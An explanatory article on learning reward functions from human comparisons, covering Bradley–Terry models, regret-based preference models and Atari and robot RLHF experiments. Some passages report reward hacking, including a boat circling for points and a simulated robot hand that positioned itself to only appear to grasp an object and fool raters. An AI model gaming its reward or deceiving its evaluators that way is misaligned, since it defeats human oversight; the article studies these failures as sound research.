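# Learning reward functions from noisy human judgments on open-ended tasks, and how to evaluate them

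## What is a reward function, and why learn one from people?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number that grades the result, and training adjusts the program to make actions with higher numbers more likely. The reward function is the rule that produces the number. An engineer can write this rule in a line or two of code for a few tasks, but nobody can do so for most useful ones. A common alternative is to ask people to judge samples of behaviour and then fit a neural network to their judgments. This network, called a reward model, then grades the program's actions. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with much of the success of ChatGPT's release, and developers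 of leading language models have used it extensively since.

### One game, step by step

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) tried a single neural network design on seven games for the Atari 2600 console. One was Pong, a video version of table tennis in which a player scores by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle. At each step, their program received an observation made up of the current screen and the three before it, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. It needed several pictures because one still image does not show which way the ball is moving. The program then picked an action from the available joystick moves, which numbered between 4 and 18 depending on the game. The reward was the change in the game's score. In Pong, this was plus one for a point won, minus one for a point lost, and zero for the great majority of steps,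 when the ball was still in play.

A policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, and training changes the policy so that it collects more reward. The next reward is not the only one that counts. The quantity to maximize is the return, a sum of all the rewards from now to the end of the game in which later ones weigh a little less:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

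Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts as about 0.37 of a point today. Future rewards are included because a good shot in Pong earns a point only once the ball has crossed the screen, and in some games the delay runs to thousands of steps. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that games with long stretches without reward, such as Montezuma's Revenge, remained a problem for this approach. Still, Mnih and colleagues beat every earlier method on six of the seven games they tried, and a human expert on three.

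Researchers did not have to define good play in these games, because the console already kept score and the games' designers had decided decades earlier what earned points. Benchmarks like this made the reward seem like the easy part of reinforcement learning, since it was supplied with the environment.

In many of these games, a player who does the wrong thing also dies or gets stuck, so an agent can make a lot of progress just by staying alive and reaching new screens. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which agents driven only by curiosity, with no reward signal, tended to reach high scores on Atari. It also cites a simulated hopping robot that reached about a third of expert performance with a reward that was the same at every step, because a robot that stays up longer collects that reward more times.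 A high score in such an environment is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned what people want.

### A reward that missed the point

A reward function can sometimes reward the wrong behavior. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most players try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) trained a policy on this score, assuming it would reflect racing performance well enough. The policy found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just after they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

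The policy maximized the reward, so this was a success as reinforcement learning. DeepMind (2020) attributes the behaviour to reward shaping, where a designer adds small rewards along the way because a single reward at the finish line is hard to learn from. With these intermediate rewards, the boat scored higher by circling than by racing. Human players had never exposed this mismatch between the reward and the intended goal because it was obvious to them that they were supposed to race.

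Rewarding completed laps instead would probably fix the boat race, but somebody has to notice each gap like this before it can be fixed. Shah and colleagues argue that the deeper problem is that training treats the reward function as the single source of truth about the best behaviour in every possible situation, including those its author never thought about. They would rather treat it as one piece of evidence about what the designers want, which may be flawed or incomplete.

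### Tasks that have no score

Many tasks have no existing numerical reward to patch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors, and it is not clear how to define "clean" in terms of camera pixels and joint angles. Summarizing an article presents a similar problem. Whether a summary is good depends on which details matter in that article, and a word count or a tally of shared phrases does not capture this.

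Here, an open-ended task is one with many acceptable results and no program that can check success. The BASALT competition that Shah and colleagues proposed consists of such tasks in the building game Minecraft. In one, the player must add a house to a village in the same style as its neighbours, without damaging anything. In another, the player makes a waterfall and takes a scenic picture of it. A paragraph of English defines each task. Instead of using a reward function, people who have read the paragraph watch videos of two attempts and pick the better one.

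A task is open-ended if a program cannot check the result, however easy or difficult the task is. A hard mathematics problem with a known answer is therefore not open-ended, and neither is a piece of software that must pass a fixed set of tests. Developers now train language models on such problems at large scale, with the automatic check as the reward. Lambert treats this as a separate stage of training alongside RLHF. Learned rewards are used for tasks that have no automatic check.

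### Recognizing good behaviour without being able to produce it

People are often quite good at judging things they could not do themselves or describe precisely. The standard illustration is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Nobody can demonstrate this flip, not having that body. Specifying it is possible but fiddly. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand and ended up with the robot's backward rotation multiplied by a bracket of correction terms:

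$$\text{reward} = \text{backroll} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{effort} + 0.05\,\text{backslide})$$

("Effort" here means a term that combines the motor commands with the joint speeds.) The robot did flip, but the researchers considered its flip much less elegant than that of a robot that learned from about 900 human choices between short clips, which took under an hour to collect. The comparison covers only one trick and the method's inventors judged it themselves, so it is more an illustration than a measurement. Still, most people would find it much easier to tell a backflip from a fall than to come up with 0.05 as the weight on sliding backwards.

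When people can demonstrate a task, inverse reinforcement learning can infer a reward function from their demonstrations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists several weaknesses of this method. Demonstrations generally do not identify a unique reward function. The method needs good demonstrators and struggles to outperform them. People also often behave differently from how they would like a machine to behave. Judging requires less of people than demonstrating does, and Lambert makes the same point about text, where it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

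### Why a model has to stand in for the person

Grading every action during training would take a person too long, although it would be the simplest way to use human judgment. Christiano and colleagues ran each Atari experiment for 50 million steps, which is about 926 hours of play at 15 steps per second. At one second per grade, a person would need nearly 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work, to train one policy on one game.

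With a reward model, 5,500 human judgments per game were enough for substantial learning on most of the games. For each judgment, a rater watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose the better one, which took three to five seconds on average. The researchers calculated that 5,000 such comparisons took about five hours of labour, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. So few judgments are enough because the reward model generalizes. Raters see less than one percent of what the policy does. The reward model learns to predict their choices, usually through a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, and then scores everything else.

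Kaufmann and colleagues point to further advantages of keeping the reward model separate from the policy. Fitting the reward model is ordinary supervised learning, which engineers understand well, and they can test it alone before any policy depends on it. The policy can then train on any amount of behaviour that no human has looked at. Learning from preferences between behaviours predates the term "RLHF", which only came in with the language-model work of the early 2020s. Two groups independently proposed the idea in 2011 under the name preference-based reinforcement learning.

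The set-up is simpler for language models than for Atari. The prompt takes the place of the screen, and the whole response counts as one action, which ends the episode. The reward model takes the prompt and response as input and outputs a single score.

### Three tools for using a reward model

Policy-gradient training samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and updates the network's parameters to make responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the update is proportional to $(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $r$ is the score, $b$ is a baseline such as the average score, and the gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more probable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the best-known variant in early RLHF, also limits how much a single update can change the policy.

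KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. It is the average, over responses that the policy itself produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for that response, so it is zero when nothing has changed. Trainers usually subtract it from the reward, with a weight $\beta$ that they choose:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

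*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without this penalty, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. Lambert reports that most RLHF systems still use the penalty in 2026, but that many developers switch it off when they train models to reason on problems with checkable answers.

Best-of-N uses the reward model without training the policy further. The system samples N responses to the same prompt, scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. This takes N times as much computation per answer. Researchers often use best-of-N as a baseline for the other methods.

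### From what people want to what the policy does

In RLHF, raters record judgments meant to reflect what people want, a reward model learns from those judgments, and the policy is trained to score well on the reward model. Each step depends only on the one before it, so the policy never learns directly from what people want. An error at any step carries through to the policy's behavior and can't be seen in the training score.

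Different people may want different things. Shah and colleagues concede that, for recommender systems (the programs that choose what appears in a feed), people can reasonably disagree about what would improve a user's well-being, and that learning from feedback can only match some particular person's view of it.

Raters' judgments can differ from what they want because they judge what they see. OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, with raters watching through a camera. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the raters approved. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

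A reward model can predict the right numbers for the wrong reason. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a reward model for the submarine game Seaquest responded most consistently to the part of the screen that displays the score. Any change in those pixels meant reward, so the model could predict reward without recognizing the digits. When the display was removed, its predictions became quite noisy. Yet a policy trained on the noisy version still played about as well, measured by the game's true score, so a flaw in the reward model does not always harm the policy.

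When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons for Pong at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the game. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it repeated the same sequence of shots in an endless rally. The early clips came from a policy that played quite differently, so the reward model had little relevant data once play improved. To address this, they collected comparisons throughout training, on the policy's current behavior. Even so, a policy trained hard enough against a fixed reward model can raise its score while the true quality of its behavior falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

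## How do comparisons between two behaviours become a reward?

Raters only pick the better of two clips, but the policy needs a numerical reward at every step. Christiano and colleagues inferred rewards from these choices using a statistical model of how people choose. They assumed that a rater has some hidden reward in mind and tends to pick the clip that contains more of it. They then trained the reward function to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this model.

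### From a choice to a probability

The database stores each judgment as two clips, A and B, and a label. A clip, or segment, is a short run of observations and actions. The label is a pair of weights, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, that add up to 1. If the rater chose A, then $\mu_A = 1$ and $\mu_B = 0$.

The reward model gives every step in a clip a number, and adding these up gives the clip's summed reward, $R_A$ or $R_B$. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank things by paired comparison, turns the two sums into a probability:

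$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

If the sums are 2 for A and 1 for B, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is 0.73. Equal sums give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The Elo system in chess uses the same curve to predict how often one player beats another from the difference in their ratings. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

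### The loss and the update

The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the predictions fit the labels:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{records}} \big[\, \mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

In the example, the record adds $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$ to the loss if the rater chose A, and $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$ if the rater chose B.

Training changes the reward model to lower this loss. The slope of the loss with respect to $R_A$ is $P(A \succ B) - \mu_A$, so less expected labels cause larger updates. The update raises $R_A$ and lowers $R_B$ with a strength of 0.27 each if the rater chose A, and does the reverse with a strength of 0.73 if the rater chose B. If we could change the two sums directly, with a step size of 1, a choice of A would move them from 2 and 1 to 2.27 and 0.73, raising the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.82. In a real network, all clips share the same parameters,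 so each update also shifts the scores of similar clips that no rater has seen.

When many raters compare the same pair, the fitted gap between the two rewards depends on how the raters split. If 73 of 100 choose A, A's reward ends up about 1 higher than B's. If all 100 choose A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the gap needs a separate limit. Christiano and colleagues used a penalty on large parameters, which they adjusted to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training comparisons.

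### An allowance for careless answers

Under the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes almost disappear when one clip is much better. At a gap of 5, the chance of choosing the worse clip is only 0.7 percent. Real raters make some errors however obvious the answer is, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 percent of answers are coin flips:

$$P'(A \succ B) = 0.9\,P(A \succ B) + 0.05$$

The allowance for mistaken labels hardly changes the prediction for close pairs (the 0.73 in the example becomes 0.71), but it matters a lot for lopsided ones. At a gap of 5, a single contrary label adds 5.0 to the loss without the allowance and 2.9 with it, and that figure can never exceed 3.0 however wide the gap gets. The gradient on the reward falls even more, from 0.99 to 0.11, so one mistaken label on an obvious pair can't distort the reward much. But when the reward model is confidently wrong about a pair,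 a correct label also does less to correct it.

### Comparisons or scores?

Raters could instead give each clip a score out of ten, and the reward model could learn to predict the scores. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on simulated robots. They also ran a test in which a program, not people, reported either the true total reward of each clip or which of two clips had more. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because rewards varied so much in size that exact totals were hard to predict. On Atari, where they had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. Since the program's scores were exact, this test measures only how easy each kind of label is to learn from.

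The length of the clip matters too. Raters need a while to understand even a very short clip, but for longer clips the rating time grows roughly in line with length. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which rating time grew this way. On the robot tasks, using single frames instead of clips would have required many more comparisons for the same result.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) tested ratings against comparisons for language models, using the same prompts and responses. Raters first marked each response on a five-point scale and then compared the two. The comparisons picked up finer differences. When two responses had the same helpfulness mark, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases. Yet the reward model trained on helpfulness marks did better on RewardBench, which uses pairs of responses where the better one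 is known. It scored 93.0, against 91.5 for the standard Bradley–Terry model trained on the comparisons.

Each comparison in this dataset also had a strength $m$, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", which the standard loss ignores. Wang and colleagues tried two ways to use it. Subtracting $m$ from the reward gap in the formula, which requires a wider gap for stronger preferences, left the score at 91.5. Multiplying each record's loss by $m$, as if a strong preference were several identical records, raised it to 92.7. Training first on the marks and then on the weighted comparisons gave 93.7. These are small differences on one benchmark, but they don't support a general rule that reward models learn more from comparisons than from marks.

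Lambert reports that developers commonly train on comparisons anyway and keep ratings as extra information. He also points out that the preferred response only has to be better than the alternative, and sometimes both are wrong.

### Ties and pairs that nobody can compare

Christiano and colleagues let raters call two clips equally good, and recorded this as a label of one half for each. The loss for such a record is lowest when the two sums are equal, so training on a tie pulls them together, with a strength of 0.23 in the example with sums of 2 and 1. Raters could also answer that the clips were impossible to compare. The researchers left those pairs out of the database, which makes sense because that answer, unlike a tie, is not evidence about the reward.

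Wang and colleagues did not allow ties because they wanted raters to look harder for small differences. Raters could say that neither response was valid, and those answers did not count. The researchers then averaged the three most similar judgments of each pair and discarded the 22 percent of pairs whose average rounded to zero. Discarding these pairs removes doubtful labels, but it also removes evidence that some responses are about equally good. Lambert describes both five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales without one. Even with the finer scale, developers have often reduced the answer to a choice between the two responses before training.

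### What the comparisons leave open

If two clips are equally long, adding the same constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the prediction, because the difference between their total rewards stays the same. The comparisons therefore can't determine the zero point of the reward, which is a serious problem in some tasks. Suppose each step in a maze gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the exit. Adding 2 to every step fits the comparisons equally well, but the agent now receives 1 for each step, so its best policy is never to leave. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by making all episodes effectively the same length, so that adding a constant couldn't change which policy was best.

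The fit sets the scale of the reward by making a gap of 1 correspond to a 73 percent preference. But we cannot tell from comparisons alone how strong a rater's preferences are, because a rater with strong preferences who is often careless makes the same choices as a more careful rater with weaker preferences. When raters all agree, the scale depends mostly on the parameter penalty and on when training stops. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned reward to have an average of zero and a constant standard deviation before using it to train the policy. They also trained several reward models on different samples of the data, normalized each one separately so that models with larger scales would not dominate, and averaged their outputs.

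*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparisons also do not show which step in a clip earned the reward. A two-step clip whose rewards sum to 2 could have rewards of 1 and 1, or 2 and 0. Only comparisons with other clips that share some of its steps can narrow this down.

### Scoring a whole response

With a language model, the two clips become two responses to the same prompt $x$, each with a single score $r$. If $y^+$ is the response that the rater preferred and $y^-$ is the other one, the loss for one record is

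$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the user prefers this answer. Training raises the second answer's score relative to the first's.

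The reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the new layer usually reads the network's internal state at the final token, by which point the network has processed the whole response. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, this state is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the new layer takes a weighted sum of them. If developers trained only this layer, the fit would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' lists. In practice, they train the whole network.

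Here each prompt has its own arbitrary zero point, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. Best-of-N is unaffected, because it only compares responses to the same prompt. The scale of the scores does affect training with a KL penalty, where doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. *From Approximation to Emergence* also warns that the choice of pairs limits what a reward model can learn. If every rejected response is obviously bad, the model may learn to recognize bad formatting but learn little about subtle falsehoods.

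### Do people choose this way?

The Bradley–Terry curve follows from specific assumptions about how raters choose. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes them as a random-utility model, in which each option's appeal is its reward plus a random error and the rater picks the option with more appeal. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the choice probabilities exactly match the Bradley–Terry formula. Other error distributions would give a different curve.

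Some patterns of choice don't fit any set of scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes how people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because a different quality decides each comparison. If all three majorities are the same size, the Bradley–Terry model fits best with equal scores for A, B and C, which give each option a 50% chance of winning every comparison.

For clips of behaviour, the standard model also assumes that only the total reward collected inside the clip matters, which is called the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), with examples like this one. An agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard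 model predicts that people are equally likely to pick either clip, but most people would surely pick the first.

They proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible play. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip with summed reward $R$ is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the total reward that perfect play would still collect from situation $s$. The two steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. The two steps away have a regret of 4, since the agent has wasted two moves and needs two more to get back. Putting regret into the same logistic curve, with lower regret preferred, gives a 98 percent chance of choosing the first clip. Where luck plays a part, the model compares the expected return of each action with that of the best action available. Buying a lottery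 ticket then counts as a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins.

### Which rewards can be recovered

Knox and colleagues also asked what could be learned from unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips. They call a preference model identifiable if every reward function that best fits such data leads to the same set of optimal policies as the true one. They proved that the regret model is identifiable. The proof relies on a clip having zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal. The highest-ranked clips therefore show the best actions in every situation, and any reward function that reproduces the ranking must make the same actions optimal.

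Partial return can fail in three ways. The first is the arbitrary zero point in tasks that can end early, as in the maze. The second occurs when clips are one step long, because the choices then don't show how much future rewards should count. The third occurs when outcomes are uncertain and the rater always picks the higher sum, because the choices may not show whether a gamble is worth taking. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with even chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The rater ranks the win first, the safe option second and the loss last, whatever the prize is, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10.

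Noise in the ratings can help here, because under the Bradley–Terry model the error rate depends on the gap between the two rewards. But the errors may be too rare to help in practice. With these rewards, a rater would wrongly choose the safe option over the win about once in 8,000 comparisons if the prize were 9, and about once in 60,000 if it were 11.

### What the human data show

To test the two models on people, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers recruited online to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. Because the researchers had set the reward and explained it, they could check how people turned it into choices. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

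The average loss on these choices was 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. This means the partial return model typically assigned a probability of 0.54 to the choice a person actually made, and the regret model 0.57. Regret describes the choices better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. The difference between the models mattered more for the learned policies. With small training sets, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, while with large ones both models always did. The evidence comes from one simple game, though the researchers designed it so that the best move was often hard to see, which should put the regret model at a disadvantage.

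The wording of the question can also shift people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used a similar game. Asking one group which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved their choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking another group which path reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect, though each group had only nine people. In a related experiment, the regret model fitted untrained people's choices better than the partial return model fitted the choices of people trained to use partial return.

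The regret model assumes that raters can recognize optimal play, which is difficult in an unfamiliar task. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, assume instead that people add the reward they have seen to the reward they believe will follow, and show that a learner can still infer people's goals when those beliefs are wrong. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret that accounts for future value but requires less knowledge of how the environment works.

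### Why the wrong model often works

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of how methods that assume people choose by partial return can succeed even if people don't choose that way. When choices follow regret but the software fits them as sums of reward, it learns estimates of each action's advantage, which measures how much worse the action is than the best one available. The best action in any situation gets 0, and worse actions get negative numbers. A policy that maximizes these numbers is also optimal under the true reward, and it is easier to train because the penalty for a mistake arrives immediately.

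Errors in the estimates can spoil this. If a series of moves returns to its starting point with a total slightly above zero, the policy can collect reward forever by repeating it. If every loop has a negative total, the policy will try to end the episode even when it should carry on. The researchers ran 1,080 trials in small grid worlds, comparing policies that treated the learned numbers as a reward with policies that took the action with the highest number. Performance differed in 75 trials, and in 73 of them the difference was in the direction expected from these loop effects. Adding steps with zero reward after the end of each episode reduced the problem, because it gave the learner a fixed zero as a reference point.

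### Choices without noise

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested a method that assumes raters make no errors at all. It describes each course of events by the totals of a few features. In a pandemic simulation, these might include the share of people in a critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and each choice of A over B becomes an inequality that the weights $w$ must satisfy:

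$$w \cdot (\Phi_A - \Phi_B) \geq \epsilon$$

Here $\Phi_A$ and $\Phi_B$ are the feature totals and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. A tie becomes an equation. A linear program, a standard method for solving many such conditions at once, finds suitable weights. The program also needs a cap on the overall size of the weights, since doubling them all would not change any choice.

A single wrong label can make the method rule out the true weights, and two contradictory labels leave it with no solution. The researchers suggest it mainly for labels from a language model, since the Bradley–Terry model was developed to describe people. The method can avoid the gamble problem because it generates its own courses of events with almost any mix of features, so its comparisons can cover many different trade-offs. In one traffic-control test, 1,000 noiseless preferences and 2,000 preferences with Bradley–Terry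 noise each produced a reward whose ranking of outcomes correlated at 0.90 with the true ranking. A program generated each set of labels to match the assumption of the method that learned from it, so the result doesn't show how well either method would handle human errors.

### When the choice of model matters

The table gives the chance that a rater picks the first option under each model. The last row assumes that actions have predictable results.

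| Options | Partial return | Regret | Partial return without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal, or two steps away | 0.50 | 0.98 | Tie |
| A gamble that won 9 but could have lost 10, or the safe option | Over 0.99 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Two complete attempts from the same start, with totals of 2 and 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1 |

Partial return and regret agree in the last row because no reward remains to be collected after a complete attempt, and the value of the shared starting point cancels out. Comparing complete attempts is therefore one way to avoid the disagreement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this, but acknowledges that long attempts make it harder to tell which actions deserve credit.

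Most language-model training is also like the last row. Both responses answer the same prompt and each one ends the episode, so the two models lead to the same loss. The models differ in a long conversation, where a reply such as a clarifying question can be valuable for what it makes possible later. They also differ when raters judge unfinished work. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge a partial chain of reasoning by where it seems to be heading, so they may prefer a promising start that has not yet earned any reward.

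## How well did learned rewards work in games with a known score?

Atari games and many simulated robot tasks already have a reward function, which makes them good tests of reward learning. Researchers can hide the score, train a reward model only on comparisons, train the policy on that reward model, and then count how many points the policy earns.

Christiano and colleagues hid the score in Atari games by covering that part of the screen in black. In the racing game Enduro, they also covered the speedometer. The end of an episode can also reveal information about the task. If a simulated robot's episode stops whenever the robot falls over, the policy gets a hint that falling is bad without any human comparison. The researchers removed these endings and added a penalty to the true reward instead, so the reward model had to learn the penalty from comparisons.

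When the score is known, a program can also stand in for the rater. This synthetic rater adds up the true reward in each clip and picks the clip with the higher total, or calls a tie if the totals are equal, so its labels contain no mistakes. If a policy trained on these labels does worse than one trained directly on the score, the method is at fault rather than the rater. If a policy trained on human labels does worse than one trained on the same number of synthetic labels, either the raters made errors or they wanted something other than a high score.

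### The experiments of 2017

Christiano and colleagues trained the policy, collected comparisons and fitted the reward model at the same time. Each batch of labels changed the reward, which changed the policy, which produced new clips to compare. The first comparisons used clips from an untrained policy, and they collected labels less frequently as training went on.

On eight simulated-robot tasks, policies trained with 700 synthetic labels did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, and with 1,400 labels they did slightly better. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to train on because it rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before a reward. Human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as synthetic ones on every task except Ant, in which a four-legged robot has to move to the right. The instructions for Ant asked raters to prefer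 clips in which the robot was standing upright, and policies trained on their choices clearly beat those trained on synthetic labels. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

The seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic labels, the policy matched or came close to one trained on the score in BeamRider and Pong. It got near that level more slowly in Seaquest and Qbert, and never did in Space Invaders or Breakout. The 5,500 human labels per game usually worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer synthetic labels. The researchers list three possible causes: labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors who labelled the same run, and an uneven pace of labelling that concentrated the labels on a few situations.

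In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, human labels worked much better than synthetic ones. The player scores by passing other cars, which a policy taking random actions rarely does, so the synthetic rater had little to reward. People tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, which gave the policy something to learn from.

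The human results come from a single run per task, while the synthetic results average three to five runs. The human results are therefore better evidence that human labels come close to synthetic ones in general than for the ranking on any one game. Human labels' advantage in Enduro also depended on the learning algorithm. When DeepMind and OpenAI researchers repeated the experiment a year later with a different algorithm, synthetic labels alone reached a score of about 1,600, compared with zero in the 2017 set-up.

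### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. They used synthetic labels for these tests, so human error can't explain any of the failures.

Collecting all the labels at the start was especially harmful and produced the endless Pong rallies described earlier. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback* that the reward model overestimates the reward in some situations that no rater has judged, and training then pushes the policy towards those situations.

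Selecting clips for comparison helped less than expected. The standard method trained three reward models on Atari and picked the pairs of clips on which their predictions differed most, on the theory that labels for those pairs would be the most informative. In some tasks, picking pairs at random worked better.

### Adding demonstrations

A reward model learns very little from comparisons if every clip is equally bad. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb ladders and jump over hazards to reach a key before scoring anything. A policy that starts from random actions almost never gets there, so a rater sees one failed attempt after another. The follow-up study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), dealt with this by adding recordings of an expert game tester playing.

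The method had three stages. First, the policy learned to imitate the recordings, which covered three to nine episodes per game. Next, raters compared clips of this policy, and the reward model trained on their answers. Finally, the policy trained on the predicted reward for 50 million steps while raters supplied more comparisons, up to 6,800 in all. At the contractors' rate of about 750 labels an hour, 6,800 comparisons take roughly nine hours. In some runs, the software added labels by pairing an expert clip with a clip from the early policy and marking the expert's as better.

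"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" tested nine games. Six came from the 2017 experiments, and the other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, were chosen because they are hard to explore. Comparisons alone led to no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Combining comparisons with demonstrations beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The learned reward could also train a policy to outperform the expert who gave the demonstrations. In Pong, the expert lost by 8 points on average, while the trained policy won by 19.

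The table compares this method's average scores with published scores for the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. The method used synthetic labels and the extra automatic labels.

| Game | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
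| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The policy trained on the learned reward outscored the policy trained on the game's own score in two games. In the other seven, it earned between 4 and 79 percent as many points. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because their raters judged less than 1 percent of the first policy's steps, while the second policy received the score at every step.

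The Seaquest result is partly a side effect of hiding the score. The player's submarine must surface for air or the game ends. With the episode endings removed, only a small penalty marked the end of a game. The extra time spent shooting enemies was worth more than that penalty, so the policy never learned to surface. Seaquest also awards far more points for bringing rescued divers to the surface than for shooting, and comparisons convey such differences in size poorly, because a clip worth 10 points gets the same label when it loses to a clip worth 11 as when it loses to a clip worth 100.

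### Four possible causes of a bad score

When a policy scores badly after training on human labels, Ibarz and colleagues see four possible causes:

1. The reward model does not fit the labels.
2. The policy fails to maximize the learned reward.
3. The raters chose the wrong clip by mistake.
4. The raters wanted something different from what the game's score rewards.

Only the first two causes can occur with synthetic labels. To tell them apart, the researchers plotted the learned reward against the true reward for fully trained policies, over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If the two rewards differ only in scale and zero point, the points fall on a straight line. With synthetic labels, they fell fairly close to a line in most games, especially over the longer stretches, so the researchers ruled out the first cause for those games.

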